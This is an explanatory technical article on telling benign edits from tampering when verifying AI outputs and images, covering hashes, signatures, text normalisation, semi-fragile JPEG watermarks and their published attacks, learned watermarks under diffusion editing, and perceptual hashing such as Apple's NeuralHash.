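# Telling benign transformations from tampering when verifying AI reasoning and outputs

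## Why an exact integrity check rejects harmless edits

An integrity check is a procedure for deciding whether data has changed since its source released it. Banks, software distributors and mail servers routinely run such checks. The common ones are exact, which means they fail if even one bit differs. Exactness suits a payment order or a program file, but it suits the output of an AI system less well. Ordinary software rewraps lines, strips formatting, reorders data fields and recompresses images as the output travels from the model to a reader, usually without altering anything the reader would care about. An exact check fails on any of these changes, just as it would on a forgery.

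People have begun to rely on AI output as a record. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design for verifiable chat transcripts, cites an American criminal case in which an affidavit used the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent, and lawsuits in which plaintiffs submitted whole chatbot conversations. But anyone can forge a screenshot or quietly edit exported text.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

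A cryptographic hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, one of the functions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), produces a 256-bit digest whether the message is a sentence or a film. Nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two messages that share one. Changing a message therefore almost certainly changes its digest, and even a small edit changes much of it. In the usual text encoding, the character 5 is 00110101 and the character 4 is 00110100, so changing "Give 5 mg daily" to "Give 4 mg daily" flips one bit out of 120 in the message but about half of the 256 bits in the digest. Adding a stray space at the end of the line has the same effect on the digest, so someone comparing digests cannot tell whether the dose changed or only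 the spacing. Cryptographers want this property because, if similar messages had similar digests, a forger could approach a target digest in small steps.

A digest alone guards only against accidents, since whoever replaces the message can replace the digest next to it. A message authentication code (MAC) closes that hole with a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST specification, define the tag $T$ as

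$$T = H\big((K_0 \oplus \text{opad}) \,\|\, H((K_0 \oplus \text{ipad}) \,\|\, M)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $M$ the message, $K_0$ the key brought to the length of one input block, and ipad and opad two fixed constants; $\oplus$ is bitwise exclusive-or and $\|$ joins strings end to end. The message enters through the inner hash, so one changed bit scrambles the tag. A MAC convinces only the people who hold the key. The receiver could have computed the same tag, so it proves nothing to an outsider.

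A digital signature removes that limit by using separate keys for signing and checking. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer hashes the message and applies a private key to the digest. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key but cannot sign with it, and the signer cannot easily disown the message later. The checker hashes the text it receives. If the digest differs, verification fails, but the failure doesn't show how much the text changed or in what way.

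### A small harmful edit and a large harmless one

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant writes the order "Give 5 mg daily" and the hospital signs it. In one copy, an added zero changes the order to "Give 50 mg daily", which is ten times the dose. In another, a summarising tool has reworded it as "The daily dose is 5 mg", which changes many more characters but keeps the dose the same. The signature check fails on both copies. A check that tolerated small changes would do worse, because any limit on changed characters loose enough to accept the rewording would also accept the tenfold dose.

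A benign transformation is a change that the people relying on the content have agreed to accept. Tampering is an unauthorized change that makes the content convey something its source did not. Both definitions depend on what people have accepted or authorized, not on the size of the change. A nurse may accept a change to "The daily dose is 5 mg", but a lawyer who wants to know whether the machine gave an order or described one may not. A doctor entitled to raise the dose to 50 mg produces exactly the same bytes as a forger making that change.

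An exact check almost never passes content that someone has tampered with (a false acceptance), but it also rejects content that has only changed benignly (a false rejection), sometimes at very high rates. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured this on an earlier scheme called Bileve, which signs a model's token IDs, the numbers that stand for the word fragments in its text. Readers receive only the text, and splitting it into fragments again does not always give the same fragments. Verification failed on 91.1% of texts that nobody had edited. When Feng and colleagues checked the stored token IDs instead, every text passed, so the re-splitting caused all the failures.

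### What the adversary may know

Error rates measured on careless software are a poor guide to how well a check will stop a deliberate attacker. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. In *Authentication with Distortion Criteria*, a mathematical treatment of authentication for content that people edit, Martinian, Wornell and Chen assume that the editor knows everything, including the rule for which edits will pass, except the secret key. An ordinary signature is the special case of their problem in which no editing is permitted. Feng and colleagues also assume an adversary who knows the scheme but lacks the keys.

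Anyone who obtains the key can pass off anything as the source's own. With a MAC, every checker holds that key, so a hospital that lets fifty pharmacies check its tags also gives them the ability to forge those tags.

The adversary may also be able to submit attempts and see the results, but this helps little against an exact check. If a tag has $\lambda$ bits, $2^t$ guesses succeed with probability $2^{t-\lambda}$. For a 64-bit tag and a tolerated forgery risk of $2^{-40}$, Sönmez Turan and Brandão calculate that the system can allow $2^{24}$ failed attempts, about 17 million, before its operators must retire the key. A tolerant check reveals more, because each result shows which side of the border an edit fell on, and a forger can keep adjusting the edit until it falls just inside.

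### Five strategies for accepting some edits

Systems that accept some edits use five strategies, often in combination. The most conservative is to normalise the content before signing it. The signer and checker both convert the text to a standard form and hash that, so differences that the conversion removes don't affect the result of the check.

A designer can instead sign invariants, which are features that every accepted transformation leaves unchanged. For the dosage order, these might be the amount, the unit and the frequency. The triple (5, mg, daily) stays the same after the rewording but changes when the 5 becomes 50. However, "Never give 5 mg daily" produces the same triple, because the features don't include negation. Image authentication uses the same idea, with relations among picture values as the invariants.

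Embedding a watermark means altering content as it is created so that it carries a hidden signal. Martinian and colleagues describe two uses of such marks. With a fragile watermark, the checker extracts the mark and treats damage to it as evidence of editing. A robust watermark holds a compressed description of the content, which the checker compares with the content received. A semi-fragile watermark is designed to survive accepted edits and break under others. A four-word order has almost no room for a mark, whereas Feng and colleagues scored 200 or 300 tokens of each text.

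Recording each edit shifts the burden to the editors. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a protocol for signing the responses of online language models, a trusted intermediary that redacts or repackages a response signs a receipt linking the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one. This suits the case of the doctor who raises the dose, because the receipt shows who authorized the change, which the bytes alone cannot show. Guan acknowledges that the receipt does not show that the edit was sensible. Where readers do not trust the editor, some systems replace the receipt with a mathematical proof that the edit belonged to a permitted set.

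The remaining strategy is for a person or a model to compare the received text with an authentic original and judge whether they mean the same thing. This strategy can accept "The daily dose is 5 mg" without anyone choosing in advance which features to check, but the judge can make mistakes, and an adversary can tailor the text to mislead the judge.

### Normalising before signing

Normalisation works best on data with a formal grammar. In JSON, the format most online services use to exchange data, a program can write the same record with its fields in any order and any spacing between them. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a single canonical form for hashing and signing, while the data can still be sent in its original layout. Guan's protocol signs that form. If a record holds a dose of 5 and an interval of one day, its signature stays valid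 when a gateway swaps the two fields or writes 5.0 for 5, but fails when the 5 becomes 50.

Email provides an example of these rules for plain text. Mail servers sign messages under a standard called DKIM. Its "relaxed" rules for the message body, reproduced with corrections in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2008), drop whitespace at the ends of lines, shrink each run of spaces or tabs to one space and ignore empty lines at the end of the message. "Give 5 mg daily" therefore has the same hash even with three spaces after "Give" and two at the end. The rules keep line breaks, so rewrapping a paragraph still breaks the signature. Markdown, the light markup in which chatbots write bold text and lists, needs another rule to remove the asterisks from "Give \*\*5 mg\*\* daily" and restore the plain sentence.

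AI agents, programs in which a language model issues commands to other software, pose the same problem. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the relay services that many users put between a model and an agent. Honest relays reorder fields, tidy whitespace and reassemble streamed pieces, so a signature over the raw bytes would cause their traffic to be rejected. Their proposed scheme instead signs a reduced version of the response, containing only the ordered tool calls (each with its identifier, name and arguments) and the reason the model stopped. In their tests, it rejected every tampered response and no honest one. The signature doesn't cover prose, so it would detect a change from "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a call to the pharmacy's system but not in a sentence on a nurse's screen, though an optional encryption layer can protect the rest of the message.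 Luo and colleagues note that signing more of the response risks rejecting honest traffic, while signing less leaves consequential fields unprotected.

The generator and the detector must both normalise the text. Feng and colleagues tested this on their own watermark, whose hidden signal depends on the preceding text. Their normaliser removes invisible characters, unifies Unicode variants, maps lookalike letters to Latin ones, ignores case and collapses whitespace. They swapped 30% of eligible letters for lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", which no reader would notice. Without normalisation, the detector flagged 33.6% of these texts as tampered and failed to recognise the rest as the model's. Normalising only in the detector raised false alarms to 38.3% and cut the share of real tampering it caught from 99.8% to 43.5%, because its text no longer matched the text the generator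 had used. With the same normaliser in both, false alarms dropped to 1.0% and the detector caught 98.3% of the tampering.

All of this assumes that the discarded formatting meant nothing. Consider a chart entry in which a doctor has struck out one order and written another, with double tildes marking struck-through text as in Markdown, and below it the same entry after an attacker has moved the tildes:

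```
~~Give 50 mg daily~~ Give 5 mg daily
Give 50 mg daily ~~Give 5 mg daily~~
```

A normaliser that strips Markdown reduces both lines to the same string, so the signature on the first is also valid for the second, which reinstates the cancelled dose.

Code has the same weakness in its indentation. *perturber* (2026), a service that makes supposedly meaning-preserving changes to text in order to test language models, offers line wrapping and Markdown removal among them, and its documentation concedes that whitespace can matter in code. In Python, indentation decides which instructions belong to which condition:

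```
dose = 5
if fever:
    if adult:
        log(dose)
    give(dose)
```

Ignoring whitespace can hide a change in meaning. In a script where indentation determines who gets a dose, indenting the last line by four more spaces can change the recipients from every patient with a fever to only the adults among them. DKIM's relaxed rules shrink both indents to one space, so a signature made under them would still be valid after the change. Normalising characters can cause the same problem. The Unicode step in Feng and colleagues' normaliser turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, which makes "10⁵ units" and "105 units" identical.

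Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, gives a condition that rules such errors out. Let enc write a meaning $x$ as bytes and dec read bytes as a meaning; then

$$\text{dec}^{-1}(\{x\}) = \{\text{enc}(x)\}$$

that is, exactly one valid byte string belongs to each meaning. A scheme can break the condition by leaving several byte strings for one meaning, as when a program reads both "1/2" and "2/4" as a half. For an integrity check the usual cost is a false rejection, although Brömme also documents attackers who exploit the spare form. A scheme can also let one byte string stand for several meanings, as the stripped chart entry does, and the result is false acceptance.

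A designer can nearly meet the condition for JSON, because its published grammar specifies which differences matter. English has no such grammar, and no whitespace or markup rule can turn "The daily dose is 5 mg" into "Give 5 mg daily". A designer can still use one normaliser for prose and another for code, and sign that choice along with the content so that an attacker cannot relabel a program as prose and re-indent it undetected.

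### Who produced it, has it changed, is it true

Whether a text has changed and who wrote it are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. Readers can use a digest printed in a newspaper to check whether a file has changed, but not to find out who wrote it. A robust text watermark can show that a passage came from a certain model even after someone has altered a few words, but it doesn't reveal the alteration. An attacker can therefore make the model appear to have written something it never wrote, which Feng and colleagues call piggyback spoofing. A signature settles both questions for the exact bytes or the normalised form, provided that the private key has stayed private and the reader trusts its owner.

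None of these tools checks whether an output is true. If the assistant writes "Give 50 mg daily" by mistake and the hospital signs the order, every check passes and the patient gets ten times the intended dose. Guan therefore claims only that AEX shows a trusted issuer signed a particular link between request and output, not that the output is true or that particular model weights produced it. Xing and colleagues' transcript system likewise does not check whether a model's reasoning is correct. It can establish only that the recorded words are the ones the user and the server both signed.

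## Telling JPEG compression from image tampering

A photograph is harder to normalise than a JSON record. JPEG, the format of most photographs online, permanently discards information, and anyone who resaves the file can change how much is discarded. Rounding the picture more coarsely before hashing it does not help, because some values always lie close to a rounding boundary and a single flipped value changes the whole digest. Researchers in the 1990s therefore looked for invariants to sign. In *Robust image authentication method surviving JPEG lossy compression*, Lin and Chang (1997) found one that follows from JPEG's arithmetic.

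### How JPEG changes a picture

A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, treating brightness and colour as separate layers. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, which turns the 64 pixel values $f(x,y)$ into 64 coefficients $F(u,v)$:

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

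where $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$ and $C(k)=1$ for every other $k$. Each coefficient measures how strongly the block contains one particular pattern of light and dark. $F(0,0)$, the DC coefficient, is proportional to the block's average brightness, and larger values of $u$ and $v$ correspond to finer detail. So far the encoder has lost nothing, since an inverse transform restores the pixels.

The loss comes at the next step, quantisation. The encoder has a table of 64 step sizes, one for each position in the block. It divides each coefficient by the step for its position and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder later multiplies that number by the step. A coefficient $p$ with step $Q$ therefore comes back as

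$$\tilde p = Q\cdot\text{round}(p/Q)$$

With a step of 10, the encoder stores a coefficient of 37 as 4, and the decoder turns the 4 into 40. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so more coefficients round to zero and take up almost no space.

### An order that compression cannot reverse

All blocks in a layer use the same table. Two coefficients at the same position in different blocks therefore go through the same division and the same rounding, and Lin and Chang saw that this can never swap their order. If $p>q$ then $p/Q>q/Q$, and rounding cannot lift the smaller number above the larger one, so

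$$p>q \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde p\ge\tilde q$$

Suppose two blocks have coefficients of 37 and 22 at the same position. With a step of 10, they become 40 and 20. With a step of 40, both become 40, because 37/40 and 22/40 both round to 1. Rounding can make them equal, but it can't put the second above the first, however many times someone resaves the picture. This is guaranteed only when both blocks use the same step each time. If the first block used a step of 30 and the second a step of 40, 37 would become 30 and 22 would become 40.

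To sign a picture, the signer pairs its blocks pseudo-randomly using a secret key. For each pair of coefficients $p$ and $q$, one from each block, the signer stores one bit, $S=1$ if $p-q\ge 0$ and $S=0$ otherwise. The verifier forms the same pairs in the received picture and checks their differences against the stored bits. For example, coefficients of 37 and 22 give $S=1$. If a forger paints over the first block and its coefficient drops to 5, the verifier finds $5-22=-17$, which contradicts the stored bit, so at least one of the two blocks has changed.

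A pasted patch may satisfy a stored relation by chance. If each relation has an even chance of holding and the relations are independent, a tampered block with ten stored relations goes undetected with probability $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. Maeno, Sun and colleagues (2006) write in *New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Watermarking Techniques Using Random Bias and Nonuniform Quantization* that the method's guarantee against false rejection under JPEG is deterministic, while its guarantee against false acceptance is statistical. Heavy compression weakens the statistical guarantee because it can make paired coefficients equal. For example, if a quantization step of 40 rounds both coefficients to 40, the pair is consistent with either stored bit.

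Real software adds some noise of its own. A decoder usually rounds pixels to whole numbers, so the next program to open the file may compute 39.8 and 40.3 where the exact values were 40 and 40, and the order has flipped. Lin and Chang found that the right design depends on how many times the picture will go through compression and on whether programs round the pixels in between. The usual remedy is a tolerance margin $M$. For received coefficients $p'$ and $q'$, the verifier reports tampering only if

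$$S=1 \text{ and } p'-q'<-M,\quad\text{or}\quad S=0 \text{ and } p'-q'>M$$

With $M=2$, the difference of −0.5 passes and the −17 from the painted block does not.

### Hiding the signature in the picture

A separate signature is easily lost when someone copies a picture into a slide or a web page. Lin and Chang's SARI (self-authentication-and-recovery images) system, described in a 2001 journal article, instead hides the signature bits in the picture as a semi-fragile watermark. It also hides a coarse copy of the picture, which a verifier can use to patch altered blocks.

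The hidden bits have to survive compression exactly, which depends on a second property of JPEG. Sun, Chang and colleagues describe it in *A New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Framework Combining ECC and PKI Infrastructures*. If the signer sets a coefficient to a multiple of some large step, a verifier can reconstruct it exactly after any JPEG compression that uses smaller steps. For example, suppose the large step is 40, odd multiples stand for a 1, and the signer sets a coefficient to 40. Compression with a step of 30 turns it into 30, but the nearest multiple of 40 is still 40, so the verifier reads a 1. Compression with a step of 90 turns it into 0, and the verifier reads the wrong bit. SARI therefore accepts JPEG only down to a quality that its designer fixes in advance. Lin and Chang's original signature, which did not use hidden bits, worked at any compression ratio.

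SARI stores the bits for one pair of blocks in other blocks, at positions that a second pseudo-random sequence selects. It leaves the DC coefficients unchanged because changing them would make the block edges visible. The verifier accepts repeated JPEG compression above the quality floor. It rejects pasted or replaced content that reverses the stored relations by more than the margin, and it shows where that content is.

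### Deleting an object inside the margin

The margin that allows for rounding noise also lets some tampering pass. Maeno and colleagues point out that a verifier ignores the stored bit whenever the received difference lies within the margin, whatever the original difference was. Suppose someone removes a handwritten clause from a scanned contract by painting blank paper over it. Blank blocks are nearly identical, so their differences are close to zero and every pair passes. Very faint additions can pass for the same reason. Scanned documents are most vulnerable because they are largely uniform background.

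Their first repair, random bias, adds a secret random number $B$ to each difference before taking its sign, so the stored bit is 1 if $p-q+B\ge0$. For the earlier pair, 37 and 22, with $B=-12$ and a margin of 10, the biased difference is 3 and the stored bit is 1. JPEG with a step of 10 makes the difference 20, or 8 after the bias, and the pair passes. Painting over both blocks makes the difference 0, or −12 after the bias, so the verifier flags the pair for falling outside the margin. With a bias of −5, the verifier would have missed the deletion, but painting over an object usually alters many pairs, each with its own bias. Quantisation can move a difference by at most one step, so a margin of at least one step still prevents false rejections under JPEG. Maeno and colleagues add that even a forger who knew the biases could stay inside the margins only by leaving visible noise where the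 smooth background should be.

The other repair, non-uniform quantisation, records whether each difference is strongly negative, near zero or strongly positive. Nine pairs have $3^9=19{,}683$ possible combinations, which the method maps to 9-bit codes to keep the watermark short. The most common combination, nine differences near zero, gets its own code. The 18,848 rarest combinations share 231 codes, about 80 to a code, so some alterations will produce the same code as the original and go unnoticed. The verifier uses different boundaries between the three categories from the signer, because compression tends to pull differences towards zero.

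Maeno and colleagues tested both repairs on photographs, scanned documents, a colour chart and a circuit diagram. They deleted, pasted, moved and recoloured parts of each picture, then compressed it with JPEG 2000, a successor to JPEG that uses a different transform. The ordering argument also holds for that transform. They set each method's margin to the lowest value that produced no false rejections and counted how many altered blocks it caught. Because they chose the margins this way, the absence of false rejections does not predict the rate on new pictures. Both repairs raised the detection rate by roughly 10% to 300% over Lin and Chang's method. All the methods missed the removal of a faint background texture, which changed the picture less than the compression did. They also did poorly on slight changes of colour, and at the strongest compression, 0.25 bits per pixel, detection was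 low throughout. Where one large flat area replaced another, the new methods could mark only its border.

### Forgeries that satisfy the stored relations

Some forgeries do not need the margin. *New Attacks on SARI Image Authentication System*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, introduces the histogram attack, in which the forger changes the coefficients but keeps their order and mean. Suppose three blocks have 10, 22 and 37 at some position. Changing these to 2, 20 and 47 keeps the order and the mean of 23, so the stored bits stay correct however the key has paired the blocks, and the forger does not need the key. The edit can strengthen or fade existing detail, but the block with the largest coefficient at a given position must still have the largest afterwards.

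A forger who knows the pairing has far more freedom, because only the relations that the signer stored have to hold. Radhakrishnan and Memon (2002), in *On the security of the digest function*, showed that an attacker can work out the pairing when a signer uses one key for several pictures. With a small number of those pictures and their signatures, the attacker can then get arbitrary images accepted under that key. A wrong guess at a block's partner agrees with the stored bit about half the time, so each signed picture eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 4,096 blocks, so each block has 4,095 possible partners. By a rough calculation, about one wrong candidate is left after 12 pictures, and almost certainly none after 20. Real blocks are not independent, so the true number of pictures needed will differ, but it grows only with the logarithm of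 the picture's size.

Radhakrishnan and Memon suggest ways to strengthen the system. Using a fresh pairing for each picture would stop evidence from accumulating across pictures, but it would not stop Wu and colleagues' other attack, which needs only one picture and access to a verifier that returns pass or fail. An attacker could, for example, raise a coefficient in one block until the check fails, then raise the same coefficient in other blocks one at a time. When the check passes again, the attacker has found the block paired with the first. Wu and colleagues propose fixes for both attacks. *On (In)security of "A Robust Image Authentication Method"* (Uehara and Safavi-Naini, 2002) describes several more ways to construct fraudulent pictures that pass, and also modifies the system to prevent them.

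*On the Design of Secure Multimedia Authentication* (Wang, Lü and colleagues, 2009) traces these attacks to a common cause, which is that many different pictures share the same features. A set of forged pictures therefore passes along with the harmless versions of the original. A test that only alters copies of the original and counts the alarms can miss this set entirely. Wang, Lü and colleagues recommend checking more features to make the set smaller, but each extra feature takes up room in the watermark and is one more thing that a harmless edit can disturb.

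### Blocks copied between pictures

Other watermarks of the period treated each block separately, which allows a simpler forgery. Suppose a hospital marks its X-rays with one key, and the mark in each block depends only on that block, its position and the key. A forger can copy the blocks containing one patient's name to the same position on another patient's scan, and every block will still verify. With enough marked pictures, a forger can assemble a mosaic that approximates almost any image. Holliman and Memon (2000), in *Counterfeiting attacks on oblivious block-wise independent invisible watermarking schemes*, attacked several published schemes in this way without the secret key and, in some cases, without knowing what the watermark was. They proposed removing the independence between blocks, which makes the attack computationally infeasible.

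SARI already has some protection, because a block from another picture will usually be inconsistent with the block it is paired with. An attacker who has learned the pairing can defeat this protection by copying paired blocks together, along with the blocks that hold their bits.

Sun and colleagues go further and cover all the blocks with a single ordinary digital signature. Compression noise can flip an occasional relation, and a hash of the relations would then no longer match. To handle this, they use an error-correcting code, which adds check bits that let a verifier repair small errors. In their example, the feature bits 0001 have the check bits 111, which the signer hides in the picture. If the verifier later reads the features as 0011, it can use the check bits to recover 0001. The check bits alone would be weak protection, because the feature bits 1111 have the same check bits. The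 signer therefore joins the features and check bits of all the blocks and signs the result. The verifier repairs the features before checking the signature, which fails if any discrepancy remains.

A block from another picture now breaks the signature unless its repaired features match the original's. But the code repairs deliberate changes as readily as accidental ones. Sun and colleagues sketch a version for SARI with ten coefficient pairs in each block. Its code can correct one wrong bit per block, so a forger can reverse one relation in every block and still pass. Public verification also means the pairing can't be secret, because anyone checking the picture must know which coefficients to compare. Sun and colleagues offered the design as a proof of concept and left detailed tests for later.

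### Harmless edits outside JPEG

The invariant holds only for JPEG compression. Cropping three pixels from the left edge moves the grid, so every block contains different pixels and all the coefficients change. Resizing has a similar effect, and Maeno and colleagues left it to future work. Some newer formats, such as HEIC on phones, can vary the quantisation step from block to block, which removes the shared step that the proof relies on. A SARI verifier may reject all these pictures, even though a viewer would call them unchanged.

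Maeno and colleagues' own solution is to widen the margin. When they signed pictures in the JPEG 2000 transform and then compressed them with ordinary JPEG, detection fell only slightly. But a wider margin also restores some of the forger's room to make changes, which random bias had reduced. A designer can also replace the features. Wang, Lü and colleagues list schemes that sign edges, statistical moments or visually prominent points, and perceptual hashes go further by reducing the whole picture to a fingerprint. Such features tolerate more kinds of edit, but they lack a proof like Lin and Chang's that a given edit will always pass.

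### Learned watermarks and generative editors

Most designers now train two neural networks together instead of choosing the features by hand. One network adds a faint pattern to the picture and the other reads it. Designers simulate compression, blur and other edits between the two, so the networks learn patterns that survive the edits the designer wants to accept. Many of these systems pair a robust mark, which identifies the source, with a more delicate one, which locates edits. This makes them semi-fragile in the same sense as SARI, although the boundary between acceptable edits and tampering now comes from training examples instead of arithmetic.

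Generative editors make that line harder to draw. When a user asks a diffusion model to replace a hat, the software typically compresses the whole picture into an internal representation, edits that and decodes it again. The decoder redraws every pixel, including the background that the user wanted to keep. In *ReliaGuard*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects existing watermarks. They made 900 edits to 300 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. For each edit, they prepared one version with the editor's complete output and another with only the edited region pasted back into the watermarked original.

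The main score is the area of overlap between the region the system flagged and the region the edit targeted, divided by the total area the two regions cover. A perfect score is 100%. The last column gives the share of the area outside the edit that the system wrongly flagged in the complete output.

| System | Overlap, edit pasted back | Overlap, complete output | Background wrongly flagged, complete output |
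|---|---|---|---|
| EditGuard | 81.78% | 16.00% | 100.00% |
| GenPTW | 91.20% | 16.09% | 99.46% |
| StableGuard | 98.16% | 16.73% | 94.61% |
| OmniGuard | 85.97% | 0.47% | 0.31% |
| APT* | 62.32% | 51.39% | 3.45% |
| ReliaGuard | 94.95% | 85.69% | 1.25% |

The edited regions covered 16% of the picture on average, so a system that flags every pixel scores 16%. EditGuard, GenPTW and StableGuard flag almost every pixel of complete outputs, while OmniGuard flags almost nothing and so misses the edit. Changing the threshold does not fix the weaker systems. When Wang and colleagues raised the thresholds until the systems flagged only about 1% of the redrawn background, EditGuard's overlap on pasted edits fell from 81.78% to 0.62%, and GenPTW flagged no edited pixels at all.

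ReliaGuard does better because it is designed for the redrawing. For each picture, it searches for a pattern that reads the same before and after a pass through the editor's encoder and decoder. When checking a picture, it looks for places where the signal is weak compared with the surroundings. The test favoured ReliaGuard, since it was trained on the same editor that produced the test edits, whereas the other systems were used as released. With an older editor, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and no retraining, it scored 81.73% on complete outputs, against 67.42% for APT*. The stronger mark also lowers image quality. On a standard scale of fidelity to the original, where higher is better, ReliaGuard's pictures average 32.7 decibels and OmniGuard's 46 or more.

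Ordinary JPEG compression now causes little trouble. ReliaGuard's overlap on complete outputs was still 83.85% at quality 75, and 84.47% after halving the resolution. Cropping the picture to half its area reduced it to 48.77%, so geometric changes remain a weak point, as they were for SARI. Small edits are also harder to find. The overlap was 91.91% for edits covering 35% of the picture and 75.71% for those covering 3%, and a changed digit on a medicine label would usually cover far less than 3%.

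The definition of a benign transformation is also open to question. ReliaGuard counts the redrawn background as benign, which is reasonable if it looks the same. But if the decoder garbles a small printed number outside the edited region, ReliaGuard is designed to treat the damage as background noise, and someone relying on that number may disagree. Maeno and colleagues exploited the same kind of tolerance with their blank paper.

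*Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) lists the distortions to accept, including JPEG at quality 60, mild noise and blur. Its method hides a message with a MAC in the picture, so the message can be checked exactly even if the picture has changed slightly. In the paper's illustrations, three generative editors each altered the same two pictures, and each left the message fully recoverable in one and destroyed it in the other. These are selected examples and give no error rate, but they show that a valid MAC in this scheme does not rule out changes to the content.

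*VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows an exact check of files that nobody has recompressed. It divides the pixels like the squares of a chessboard. One network uses the white squares to compute small changes to the black ones, and another uses the changed black squares to compute changes to the white ones. A verifier with an untouched file can recompute these changes and subtract them in reverse order, which restores the original picture bit for bit. This doesn't work after lossy compression, so the verifier then has to rely on a robust mark to identify the source and a delicate one to locate edits.

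Detectors that use no watermark offer little help with generative edits. *Dual-Guard* (2026) attributes this to diffusion tools, which leave few of the traces that such detectors look for. Wang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. TruFor, one such detector, scored 63.09% on pasted edits to one set of photographs and 5.23% on the complete outputs. *Dual-Guard* also warns of spoofing, in which attackers use a generator to produce harmful pictures that carry someone else's watermark.

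An attacker may also remove the mark. *RecoverMark* (2026) raises this problem with EditGuard and OmniGuard, which locate edits by damage to a fragile mark and so cannot locate them once the whole mark is gone. Removal can be easy. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) applied 55 transformations to five systems that hide a message in one region of a picture. The strongest systems often withstood compression, blur and noise, but none withstood everything. Shifting or warping the picture did serious damage, and regenerating the marked region reduced the recovered message to random bits in nearly all systems. Sometimes editing a different part of the picture also destroyed the message. The researchers did not tune the transformations to any particular system, so an attacker could use them without knowing which watermark a picture carries. A verifier who finds no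 mark cannot tell whether someone removed it, a harmless edit destroyed it, or the picture never had one.

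## Matching altered images by perceptual hash

A perceptual hash is a short string that should stay nearly the same for images that look alike. An attacker who can edit a picture can remove its watermark, but cannot change a hash that someone else has stored. Platforms use perceptual hashes to find re-uploads of known pictures, and a verifier can sign one in place of an exact digest. An attacker may want a dissimilar picture to match (a collision), which in an authenticity check is a false acceptance, or may want a copy of a listed picture not to match (evasion).

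### From picture to bits

Most perceptual hashes simplify the picture, extract features, and turn the features into a code, the three steps set out in *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A common version of pHash, a widely used open-source design, shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses. It keeps the 64 coefficients for the coarsest patterns, then writes 1 for each coefficient above their average and 0 for the rest.

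Suppose a hash uses four coefficients, 90, −12, 33 and 5. Their average is 29, and each bit is 1 if its coefficient is above the average, so the bits are 1010. Recompression might change the coefficients to 88, −10, 27 and 6, with an average of 27.75. The third coefficient, which was close to the average, is now below it, so the bits become 1000. Perceptual hashing therefore still has the rounding problem that made exact hashes of pictures unreliable. To allow for it, the verifier counts the bits that differ, called the Hamming distance, and declares a match if the count is below a threshold.

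The shrinking step makes the hash unsuitable for detecting small edits. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, each of the 32 columns averages over a width of 125 pixels, so a digit 30 pixels wide on a medicine label barely affects the result. Changing that digit will probably leave the hash within the threshold, even if the editor isn't trying to evade detection. A match is evidence that two pictures are broadly the same, but it is little evidence that no small edits were made.

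### Moving the threshold

Suppose a signer stores the 64-bit hash of a photograph. A recompressed copy differs from it in 3 bits, a cropped copy in 10, and an unrelated picture in 14. The last column below gives the chance that two hashes would match if every bit were set by a coin toss.

| Differing bits allowed | Recompressed copy | Cropped copy | Unrelated picture | Chance match of random hashes |
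|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | match | no match | no match | 1 in 2.2 trillion |
| Up to 11 | match | match | no match | 1 in 20 million |
| Up to 15 | match | match | match | 1 in 82,000 |

The strictest setting falsely rejects the crop, and the loosest falsely accepts the unrelated picture. The middle setting gets all three right. But a copy tilted by a few degrees might differ in 16 bits, and then no threshold could accept it without also accepting the unrelated picture.

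Zhang and colleagues chose their pHash threshold by comparing every pair among 157 different photographs, 12,246 pairs in all. The closest pair differed in 12 bits, so they set the threshold at 12. If each hash bit were set by a fair coin toss, the chance of finding any pair that close would be only about 1 in 360. Real photographs share features, such as sky at the top or a face in the middle, so their hashes tend to be closer than random ones, and the figures in the last column of the table are too optimistic.

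### Apple's NeuralHash

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service (New America, *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*, 2021). Each phone would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash for each of these photos and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes from child-safety organisations. Apple's servers could read the matches only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Staff would then look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

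NeuralHash uses a neural network to extract features from a 360 by 360 pixel image as a list of 128 numbers, $z$ (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*). A fixed matrix $B$ combines these into 96 sums, $y=Bz$, and each sum supplies one bit, 1 if positive and 0 if negative.

In its security review, Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the CSAM list. It assumed a much higher rate, one in a million, when it set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. That calculation covers only accidental matches, and an attacker could still send someone 30 pictures forged to match the list.

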